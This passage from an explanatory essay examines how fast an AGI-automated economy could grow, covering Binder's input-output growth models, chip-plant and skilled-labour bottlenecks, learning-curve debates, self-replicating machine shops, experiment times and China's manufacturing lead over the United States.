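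Binder is much less sure of these later additions. Economists have measured how firms replace machines with workers after small changes in wages, and he applied their estimates to a fall in labour costs of more than 90%. The figures on badly managed plants come from recent data, and he doesn't know whether they fit the factories of 1947. He thinks a 10% cut in the capital in most equipment is probably a cautious assumption, but he isn't sure the larger cuts are achievable. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated how much designers could cut the capital in each type of equipment, and no measurements support its estimates. The growth rates of 0.88 and 1.12 therefore deserve far more weight than the rate of 1.8.

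Binder also hasn't recalculated the effects of depletion for these methods. If switching to electricity slowed them in the same proportion as before, a growth rate of 1.12 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.7, and doubling would again take about a year. The factories of 1947 had few pollution controls, so copying them would save some capital but pollute the air and rivers more.

### Why growth theory allows this

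Most economic models predict slow growth because each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers is fixed. Firms eventually invest only enough to replace the machines that wear out, and further growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens in these models when machines can also do the workers' jobs. In the simplest case, total output is:

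*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *K* is capital, *L* is human labour and *B* is how much each worker produces. *A* is now a single number, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Each extra robot supplies its own labour, so the millionth machine adds as much as the first. If owners save a share *s* of output and capital wears out at a rate *d*, capital grows at a rate of *sA* − *d*. When they save everything, this is the same as the formula for one industry, which has (1 − *a*)/*b* in place of *A*. Economists already knew that such an economy would keep growing without better technology. Binder estimates how fast it would grow, using data from real industries.

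Natural resources could bring back diminishing returns, since nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at below 5%. If it stayed at 5% while everything else expanded, growth would slow, but it would take ten doublings of capital, roughly a thousandfold increase, to reduce output per unit of capital by about 29%. In the very long run, the growth rate would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so if technology improved by 1% a year, output would still double about every three and a half years.

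Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers the argument that growth would keep accelerating if automated workers also improved technology. It treats this argument as strong but not decisive, because bottlenecks other than labour may also limit growth today.

### How much depends on full automation

Some economists use similar theory and reach very different forecasts. Jones and Tonetti model an economy where AI automates more and more tasks, but doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another. People improve slowly, so the tasks they still do limit growth even after machines do most of the work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti calculate output to be only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

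These forecasts don't contradict Binder's calculation, because he assumes that machines can do all the necessary work. He argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. The necessary work is mainly in manufacturing, construction, mining and power supply, so his assumption doesn't require machines to do every job in the economy.

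The requirement is still very demanding, and the calculation gives no reason to think that anyone will meet it soon. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the input-output tables can't show whether a robot will be able to repair a smelter, and they don't include the tacit knowledge of the people who repair it now. Binder assumes that AGI would have those skills.

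Economic data offer one way to check whether machines have started to reproduce without people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital instead of labour, counting every stage of the supply chain. If machines made a product by themselves, from the mine onwards, this share would be 100%. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. Capital's share of income across the whole economy was rising, but that can happen for many reasons. The flat figures suggest that industry is still far from nearly complete automation. They don't count against Binder's growth rate, which would apply only after that point.

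## Getting from today's economy to a self-expanding one

The maximum growth rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of clothes, restaurant meals and office space, but it has very few robots, and machinery is only about 1% of its output. Even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would need many more machine tools before they could build robots in large numbers. An economy that could eventually double every year would therefore take several years to double the first time.

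### A simple model of the first doubling

Binder first estimated the delay with a model that splits the economy in two. One part is today's economy, which produces *Y* a year and doesn't grow. The other is an automated sector, which starts with no capital. It reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the maximum growth rate *g*. Investors also give it a share *s* of today's output each year. Its capital therefore grows by:

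d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

Starting from zero, this gives *K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1). Suppose the sector needs *k* units of capital to produce one unit of output a year. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the whole of today's economy, which happens when *K* reaches *kY*. The time this takes is:

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

If *g* is 0.7, *k* is 2 and *s* is 0.1, the first doubling takes 3.9 years. The automated sector produces 7% as much as today's economy after one year, 22% after two and 51% after three. The second doubling takes 1.5 years. The third takes 1.2 years, close to the one-year doubling time that a growth rate of 0.7 gives in the long run.

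A *k* of 2 fits American data fairly well. *The AI industrial explosion* puts productive capital at $34 trillion, about 1.7 times US GDP in 2017. Counting all fixed assets, including housing, would raise the total to roughly $50 trillion and *k* to about 2.6, which would lengthen the first doubling to 4.2 years.

The share that investors contribute has a fairly modest effect on the timeline because the formula uses its logarithm. Doubling the share to 20% saves about a year, and cutting it to 1% adds about three. Using more cautious values for the rest of the formula, Binder found that the first doubling would take about five years if investors contributed 13% of GDP, the share Americans now spend on new buildings, equipment and housing. It would take about twelve years with 0.1% of GDP, or roughly $30 billion a year. A few large companies could afford that much without government help.

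However, the formula treats every dollar of today's output as equally useful to the automated sector. Haircuts can't be used to build machine tools, and shampoo factories can't easily switch to making lathes. A better estimate requires tracking each industry separately.

### Seventy-one industries at once

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much capital to add to it. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, or use more steel, power and machinery than other industries supply. The planner must also keep people's consumption at or above today's level. A computer finds the fastest route to the mix of industries that grows at the maximum rate.

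Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer, and electricity takes the longest of the important industries. People already use a great deal of electricity, which leaves little to divert, and today's grid needs about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Binder treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

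The table gives his results for electricity and other utilities when plants run around the clock. The lag is the average delay before new capital starts work.

| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond today's consumption | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
| At most 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
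| At most 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then over 3.3 |

Each cell gives the time to the first doubling, then the additional time to the second. Binder's summary for general readers, in which electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two, comes from the middle column. Working hours matter about as much as construction delays. If plants kept today's hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with no construction delays.

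Reinvesting more than about 70% of output makes almost no difference, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster in the early years. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use to industry.

Four years is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. The model's planner knows in advance which industries will run short, while real investors would have to find out from rising prices and delayed orders. The model also assumes that robots can do every job from the first day, and it leaves out the cost of replacing oil. But Binder points out that companies will probably have automated a good deal and built up machinery industries before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

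The number of robots in the model passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This is broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a demand shock. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the model can't represent a shortage of a specific part such as reducers. It treats the materials and parts in a robot as 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

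### Why goods would become dearer first

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first in an industrial explosion, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery, materials and construction workers. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to reopen idle factories and run others for longer, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. For the first year or two, an industrial explosion could look much like an ordinary investment boom.

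In the model, the planner must keep living standards from falling. They can't rise immediately either, because several industries already sell consumers everything they can spare. In a real boom, a family building a house would compete with robot companies for builders and cement. Several years of higher prices before any visible benefit could easily turn voters against the project.

### Chip plants

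Dividing the economy into 71 industries obscures even more detail than dividing it into 400. One reader of Binder's series thought the main obstacle might be leading-edge computer chips, which have the smallest features and run most advanced AI. The reader wasn't sure that more spending could make up for the years it takes to build chip plants.

Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that a larger chip industry could make up for slow construction, but this would require a lot of building. If the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and a chip plant takes three years to build, chipmakers need about five plants under construction for every one in operation.

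Chipmakers today have far fewer than five plants under construction for each working one, so for the first three years chips would have to come from plants they had already begun. The reader replied that the shortage might come at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder said his results for the transition made him doubt there would be a shortage. But those results are poor evidence about chip plants in particular, because the official 71-industry tables group chip plants with makers of computers and measuring instruments.

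*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, makes a more detailed case for delay. A leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. A silicon wafer then goes through thousands of steps, which can take months, and a small change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Engineers can't yet simulate this accurately, so they run real wafers, look for faults, adjust the machines and try again. Getting a new process to work well has usually taken one to two years.

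The engineer imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. It could analyse defects and plan construction much faster, but it couldn't make concrete harden sooner or reveal a fault that appears only after months of use. Capable robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in these plants except maintenance and repair. The essay concludes that growth in leading-edge capacity would rise from 14% a year to only 17–18%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of just over five.

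The engineer calls this figure a guess, and it covers only the next two or three years. It seems reasonable for that period, when most new capacity will come from plants already under construction. It is much less persuasive for later years, because nearly all the listed delays affect how long one plant takes to build, not how many plants companies can build at once. Equipment is the exception, because every leading-edge plant needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

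### How many chips the first robots would need

Chip plants will delay the first doubling only if robots and AI workers need more chips than existing plants can make. Binder estimates that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, can do the mental work of about 130 people. That is about 16 people per chip, enough to run four robots around the clock, so 20 million robots would need about 5 million H100s.

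Chipmakers already produce that much computing power in months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom alone could supply enough for the 20 million robots in two and a half quarters. But if a mind needs 100 times as much computing power as Binder assumes, it would take more than 60 years. Uncertainty about how much computing power an AI worker needs therefore matters far more than the speed of construction.

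Supply is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. That is down from about sixfold in 2023, but still faster than the growth of Binder's automated economy. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

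Growth this fast can't come mainly from new plants if leading-edge capacity is rising by only 14% a year. Part of the growth comes from better chips. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Chip plants didn't expand by 65% in those three months, so chipmakers have presumably also switched production lines from chips for phones and other products to AI chips. Once AI chips take up most of the leading-edge capacity, that source of growth will end, and plant construction times will matter much more.

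Better designs could still help after that. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips therefore seem unlikely to limit the first doubling if AI workers need about as much computing as a human brain, but they could well limit the third or fourth.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

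Chip plants also depend on experienced people. In his debate with Cotra, Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee expects to find such tacit knowledge, know-how that people have but have not written down, throughout the economy.

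Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this know-how, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that future AI may be so good at learning that it could work out a missing skill from textbooks and experiments, even if it did the job badly at first.

Lee wasn't sure that automation would be so profitable. If a plant ran no faster without its staff, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that they weren't being built because Taiwanese expertise is hard to move to America. If so, Cotra's first reply is stronger, because a company that managed to record that expertise could make a fortune.

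Her second reply is weaker for chips than for most products, because trial and error is slow in chipmaking. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI gets only four rounds of results a year, though it can test many variations in each round. An AI learning to run a sawmill would see the result of each adjustment within minutes.

Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than any likely transition, because the experts wouldn't vanish. It fits Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI, which has to survive the death of every human, better than it fits an industrial explosion. A growing chip industry would keep its experts but have to spread them over more and more plants. AI could help a great deal with this, because developers can copy an AI that has learned the job into every new plant, whereas a senior engineer has to train successors one at a time. The AI would still have to learn the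 quirks of each new machine.

Some researchers think that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip production more than anything else. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue that this shortage makes a total of more than 10³⁶ calculations by 2034 unlikely, though they think a large expansion of chip manufacturing is plausible. That total would allow about 30 trillion years of thinking at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the estimate for a human brain that Binder uses. The limit could matter for training giant AI models, but it is far too high to hold back the first few million robot workers.

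### When one task in twenty is too many

Robots may be unable to do some tasks for years. Binder claims that production could still grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people, and this is right in the simplest case. If a hundred workers each spend 5% of their time on a task that no robot can do, that task takes the equivalent of five full-time workers at today's output. Once robots do everything else, all hundred can work on it full-time, and output can rise 20-fold, or a little over four doublings.

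This works only if all hundred can do the job. If just ten have the skill, output can only double before others need training. If the task is already the full-time work of five specialists, robots free none of their time, so output can't grow until someone trains a sixth.

How much this matters depends on how long training takes. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* estimates that training takes eight to ten weeks for the simplest technician jobs in a chip plant and two years for a full qualification. Delays of that length would slow the first doubling but not prevent it. AI could shorten them by guiding beginners through each step, as Forethought expects it to do for manual workers generally. Skills that take ten years of practice and depend more on touch than on instructions would be a bigger problem.

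Fixed sites, such as Lee's mine in Chile, limit growth most where each site has few workers now. Automation doesn't free the only attendant at a pumping station, so 20 times as many stations would need 20 times as many attendants.

The claim is weakest for a part that has no substitute. ASML's customers already wait 12 to 18 months for a lithography machine, and assembling and installing one takes seven to nine months. Suppose people still had to polish the machine's mirrors by hand, and the number of skilled polishers doubled only every five years. Leading-edge chip production would soon be unable to grow any faster than that, no matter how many truck drivers and accountants were looking for work. This would be true even if the polishers were far less than one in 20 workers.

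Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no productivity growth from then until 2023. Past growth has therefore depended on firms automating one weak link after another. This suggests that rapid growth may not continue if the list of tasks left to humans stays fixed, but it also shows that firms have been quite good at shortening that list.

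By Binder's own figures for the transition, production would take most of a decade to grow 20-fold. That seems plenty of time for engineers to automate the last tasks if AGI is helping. But they might have only a year or two before a scarce part began to slow everything that depends on it.

They could also change their designs to avoid needing the part. Another reader of Binder's series suggested that chipmakers might expand production of older types of chip much more easily than production of the most advanced ones, since the older types don't need ASML's most advanced machines. Many robots could probably run on older chips. But older chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing, and electricity is the industry that takes longest to double in Binder's model.

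## How far better technology could speed things up

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double about once a year if machines use only methods people have already used. But he argues that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and their inventions would transform production even more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to improve factories much earlier, and he and Davidson have debated how large the improvement would be.

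### What a smarter designer learns from each robot

In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar assumed that robot costs would fall along the learning curves of human industries. Kokotajlo objected that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built, so it would need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost. Davidson agreed that it might learn ten times as much per robot, but he expected this to cause a single jump, after which costs would fall by the same proportion per doubling as before. If people could reach one-month doublings with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach them with 10 billion. Kokotajlo thinks the curve would be steeper, so the superintelligence's lead over human engineers would keep growing.

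Suppose the number of robots doubles in a year at first, and people would need three doublings to halve the cost. Learning ten times as much from each robot is equivalent to 3.3 extra doublings of experience, which would cut both the cost and the doubling time by a factor of about 2.2. The table compares this jump, assuming it comes at the start, with two steeper learning curves.

| How costs fall | First doubling | Seventh doubling | Time for sixteen doublings |
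|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every three doublings, as with people | 12 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| Tenfold jump in learning, then the same curve | 5.6 months | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| Halve every two doublings | 12 months | 6.5 weeks | 4 years |
| Halve every doubling | 12 months | 6 days | 2 years |

The early doublings take most of the time, and only the jump shortens the first one. A moderately steeper curve therefore saves less time than the jump, even though it eventually gives faster growth. The date at which factories make a billion robots a year depends less on which estimate of the curve is right than on how much a superintelligence could improve the first robot factories.

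Davidson's main objection to a steeper curve is that it implies an implausibly large gap between how much AI and people learn from each robot. In the bottom row, five doublings would cut costs as far as fifteen would for people, so the AI would in effect learn about 1,000 times as much per robot. Kokotajlo replied that such gaps appear whenever engineers get something right the first time. Ancient builders might have needed a thousand failed rope bridges to find a good design, while modern engineers can calculate the loads and build one that holds. He also doubted that ten-year-olds running a robot factory would ever match Tesla's quality just by making ten times as many robots.

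Davidson accepted much of this. He thought people might reach a limit that a superintelligence could pass, and that better ways of doing research might make the gain 10,000-fold instead of tenfold. But neither he nor Kokotajlo had data to settle the question. Kokotajlo predicted that car companies would have different learning curves, and Davidson answered that different starting levels of technology could explain that for a while.

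The rope bridge is a good example of what accurate theory can do. Engineers can calculate the tension in a rope, but they can't yet predict which step in a chip plant will cause a defect. A superintelligence would probably avoid more trials where physics already gives good predictions than where it first had to discover what goes wrong.

### How quickly an energy supply can copy itself

In the fourth part of his technical series, Binder asked how fast an economy could grow with better technology, starting with its energy supply. He used energy payback times. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

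This time limits growth. If all the panels' energy goes into building more panels, their number can grow by at most a tenth per day, so it doubles in just under seven days at best. Doubling takes less than ten days because the new panels help build the next ones. Any economy that runs on these panels has the same limit, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. In Binder's input-output tables for an economy that runs on solar electricity, power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, the longest of any industry he lists, compared with 29 days for machine tools and 19 days for steel. Solar power is therefore the most obvious thing to improve.

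Most of the mass in a solar panel helps it last outdoors for about 25 years, but a rapidly growing economy would do better with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With help from the AI model Claude, Binder designed a system in which every part has to last only one year.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out over the ground like the sheeting farmers lay on fields, and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that can absorb sunlight in a layer half a micrometre thick. The layers form a tandem cell, in which one captures visible light and the other infrared. Batteries made mainly from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry power to the factories.

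Building the system, including storage and 1,000 km of cable, takes about 0.9 megajoules of energy per watt of average output. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or just over ten days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into cables, pylons and other electrical equipment, and about a sixth into the panels. Better panels alone would therefore help less than moving the factories closer to them.

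Factories have to make all these parts, and building the factories takes energy too. This energy matters more in a fast-growing economy because its machines are newer. If the economy grows by 10% each day, the average machine is only ten days old, so it has had little time to make up for the energy that went into it. Binder next counted this energy, and then the delays in building the factories and supplying the materials.

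| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, counting factories | Shortest doubling time, counting delays too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

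The delays are small because Binder assumes abundant robot labour and puts the plants in the supply chain next to one another. He had Claude estimate how long each plant would take to build, and it estimated two to three weeks for most and up to five for the hottest furnaces, because their linings crack if they warm up too fast. Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months to start trial production. If new equipment took three months on average to start work, the 13-day doubling time would become about seven weeks. That would still be several times faster than anything Binder found with existing methods.

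Doubling times would still be short without the lightweight factories. When Binder assumed that suppliers would need as much equipment as today's industries use, the shortest doubling time for the same solar system rose from 13 days to 32. However, at 100 terawatts, only a few doublings beyond the world's present power supply, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium.

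### What cheap energy would leave unsolved

The energy supply could double in two weeks at the fastest, and the whole economy would take longer. In Binder's figures for today's fossil fuels, the tightest limit from any one industry he lists would allow the economy to double in four weeks, but the maximum growth rate for all industries together gives a doubling time of seven months.

In the same tables, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5, which means doubling every five to six months. An economy that runs on today's solar panels would gain much more, because it starts from a rate of only 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. Even perfect solar power would leave both economies far from doubling every two weeks. To reach that rate, engineers would have to redesign machine tools, vehicles, robots and chip plants as thoroughly as Binder redesigned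 the solar panel.

Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the new energy supply. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and silicon chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to analyse from basic physics. His uncertainty seems justified, because a solar film is simple enough for robots to make by the square kilometre, while a robot has dozens of precise moving parts. Nobody has worked out a design as detailed as the solar film's for a robot factory that could copy itself in weeks.

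### Smaller machines

Making machines smaller is another way to speed up their reproduction. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the idea to a 1959 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined an operator using a remote-controlled machine shop to build a quarter-size copy of it. The copy could then be used to build an even smaller shop, and so on until the machines were tiny.

Small machines are faster because their tools travel shorter distances. Suppose an engineer shrinks a lathe to a fifth of its size in every direction but moves its cutting tool at the same speed. Each cut is a fifth as long, so the lathe finishes a proportionally smaller part in a fifth of the time. The part and the lathe both weigh 1/125 as much as before, so the small lathe produces five times as much per hour relative to its own weight.

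In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman uses this reasoning to design a machine shop that weighs about 50 kg and fits in a shed one metre across. It holds a robot 30 cm tall, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and attachments for making ball bearings and winding motors. He estimates that a human machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary shop. At one-fifth scale the work takes a fifth as long, and working without rest makes it another four times faster. He then doubles the time because the robot is clumsier than a person, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

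Carl Feynman imagines starting with one of these sheds on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. After one year there would be about a thousand, and after three years a billion. Small machines copy themselves fastest, so he would have them build full-sized equipment only near the end.

The shed can't make all of its own parts, though. Each new shed needs a package of electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other parts that weighs about a kilogram, and at first it also needs steel and electricity from outside. In the last five weeks of the plan, other factories would have to supply 500 million of these packages. One reader objected that steel parts make up most of the weight but much less of the value and effort. Carl Feynman agreed that the other parts are far more valuable per kilogram, and said the project would take many years. His five-week doubling time is therefore believable for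 simple metal machinery, but not for the chips and motor controllers that run it.

Some processes also work badly at small scale. A small furnace has more surface area relative to its volume and loses heat faster, so Carl Feynman guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One mill of that size could supply 15,000 sheds. Electric motors have to be larger relative to the rest of a small machine, which offsets part of the gain.

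Earlier designs for self-copying machines suggest a somewhat slower pace. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* finds that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of a machine's mass, so a machine 125 times lighter would copy itself only about 3.3 times as fast, rather than five times. NASA's proposed 100-ton lunar factory would have copied itself in a year, and another proposed machine, weighing about 20 kg, in four and a half months. Scaling from these two figures gives between two and six months for a 50 kg shed. But designs vary widely around this trend. One only four times heavier than NASA's would have taken 54 years, and nobody has built any of these three machines.

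### Nanotechnology and living things

Davidson and Hadshar expect the shrinking to end in nanotechnology, and they used fruit flies to estimate how fast it could reproduce. One reader fairly asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Living things show that certain rates are physically possible, but they don't set a maximum, just as no animal's top speed limits how fast a car can go.

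Kokotajlo gives the example of algae, which can double within hours using sunlight and simple chemicals. This is strong evidence that no physical law requires solar machinery to take months to copy itself. But an industrial economy also has to generate electricity for other machines, build large rigid structures and send energy over long distances, and algae do none of these. Algae are also made mostly of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, whereas making steel and copper from ore takes a lot of energy, however small the machines are.

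Binder thinks nanotechnology would still face many of the constraints in his solar design. If tiny machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would need batteries and cables similar to conventional ones, and the energy supply would still take weeks to double. If they could do all their work where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's work suggested using biology only for the initial rapid growth. Small organisms that breed like fruit flies would multiply into a large mass of living material, then transform into large biological robots, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Those robots could build ordinary mines and factories. Like Cotra's partly biological machines, they would not depend on the world's supply chains for gearboxes and magnets. But this approach would require a mastery of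 biology that nobody has today, and we can't infer from its doubling time how long that mastery would take to achieve.

### How hard the inventions are

Denain and his colleague Ho made this complaint about the whole debate in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). They think AI could quite plausibly become far better than human experts soon after it automates AI research. But forecasters often assume that such AI would then invent nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho say very few people have worked out how hard such technologies would be to develop, beyond obvious comparisons such as an axe being easier than a nuclear weapon. They consider the growth of fruit flies weak evidence by itself, because nobody knows whether the comparison applies to machines.

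Denain and Ho propose that researchers pick one technology and define it exactly. The researchers would then state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what robots they control, and estimate how long the work would take. Changing the assumptions would show which ones matter. Denain and Ho could think of only one public example, Binder's solar system.

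To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI starts with something easier to picture, such as a billion AIs that each match a top human expert. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise, the disagreement would at least narrow to what extra ability would make the difference.

Denain and Ho also defend this kind of forecasting by citing past successes, though they admit that they chose favourable examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. These examples support using calculations to judge what is possible, but they also show that decades can pass between a correct calculation and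 a working machine.

Binder's work has the same gap. He allows for decades of engineering advances before his solar system exists, and his two-week limit applies only after that. How quickly AI could complete that engineering depends largely on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort if progress depended only on thinking. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in their conservative forecast, research effort grows 10-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

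Multiplying the required effort by ten is a poor way to account for the time experiments take, because more thinking can't always replace waiting. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* imagines sending more and more engineers to speed up an assembly line. Progress would be faster at first, but even an infinite number of engineers could achieve only so much in five minutes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so a century's worth of advances could come mostly from mathematics, computing and fields that rely on simulation. This is a good argument about overall progress but a much weaker one about industry, because a robot factory needs motors, chips and power all at once, and advances in mathematics can't make up for gearboxes that wear out.

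Running experiments in parallel saves time when they don't depend on one another. Suppose engineers have 1,000 gearbox designs and each test takes a month. With ten test rigs the work takes more than eight years, and with 1,000 rigs it takes one month. People directed by AI could build and run the extra rigs before robots could do so. Extra rigs don't shorten successive rounds of testing and redesign, like those for robot hands, because each round depends on the failures found in the previous one, but a better designer could reduce the number of rounds.

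AI can sometimes shorten the test itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, predicted how many times 123 large battery cells could be charged before losing a tenth of their capacity. They charged and discharged about half of the cells only 50 times, used a physical model to estimate what was happening inside, and compared the results with old data on other batteries. The system then uses those predictions to estimate the lifetimes of prototypes that nobody has built (University of Michigan, *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days data*, 2026). The average error was 7.2%. The researchers estimate that the evaluation took 33 days instead of 1,333, making it 40 times faster.

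This is impressive evidence that today's test times aren't fixed. But Zhang and colleagues still had to make about half of the prototypes, and they relied on years of public records of batteries wearing out. A new technology may have no such records, and a part may fail in a way that its first 50 cycles don't reveal.

Perovskite solar panels are one technology with few records. According to Perovskite-Info's *Establishing a durability learning cycle for perovskite solar modules*, researchers need to leave panels outdoors until they fail, find out why, and develop tests that cause the same failure sooner. They have rarely done even the first step, and passing a 1,000-hour laboratory test doesn't guarantee that a panel will last outdoors.

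But Binder's panel has to last only a year, which looks achievable. *Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring of (Lab- and Industry-scale) Perovskite-Based Solar Cells* reports that six industrial-size panels, with perovskite on top of silicon, ran stably for a year in Berlin. Binder's design uses two perovskite layers with no silicon, inside a very thin film, so engineers would have to test it separately. Designing for a short life speeds up research as well as growth, because each round of full outdoor testing would take at most a year instead of decades. His battery may need more work, since its catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours so far.

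Good simulations could reduce the number of rounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects them to replace many physical experiments in materials science and robotics. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a more limited use, in which researchers check a simulation against real measurements, then use it to rule out poor candidates and save laboratory time for the best ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that simulations are often crude approximations and can't simply replace experiments. All three could be right about different problems. Simulations of the current in a cable are already very accurate, but researchers would need to check a simulation of moisture seeping through a damaged plastic film for a year against real films.

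If AI made engineering ten times as fast, as a century of progress in a decade would imply, 30 years of work on a solar power system like Binder's would take three. In his model of the transition with existing methods, the first doubling of electricity production takes about four years. If work on the new system began at the start of the transition, the system could shorten that doubling by at most a year, though it could make later ones much faster. It could shorten the first doubling more if AI finished most of the research before robots were ready to multiply.

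## What existing manufacturing capacity is worth

If robots could soon build factories quickly, the value of a country's existing factories would depend on how fast industry doubles. A country with twice its rival's capacity is one doubling ahead. If both countries' industries double every year, the rival reaches the larger country's present capacity in one year, but if both grow by 10% a year, it takes about seven.

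In general, a country with *R* times as much capacity as another is log₂ *R* doublings ahead, and its lead in years is log₂ *R* multiplied by the doubling time.

### China's lead over the United States

Chinese manufacturers added $4.66 trillion of value in 2024, 1.6 times the $2.91 trillion added by American manufacturers, according to World Bank data in The Global Economy's *China* and Trading Economics' *United States*. The National Academies' *US Should Substantially Boost Support for Manufacturing USA Program* gives a wider gap, with China at around 35% of gross world manufacturing and the United States at 12%, a ratio of 2.9.

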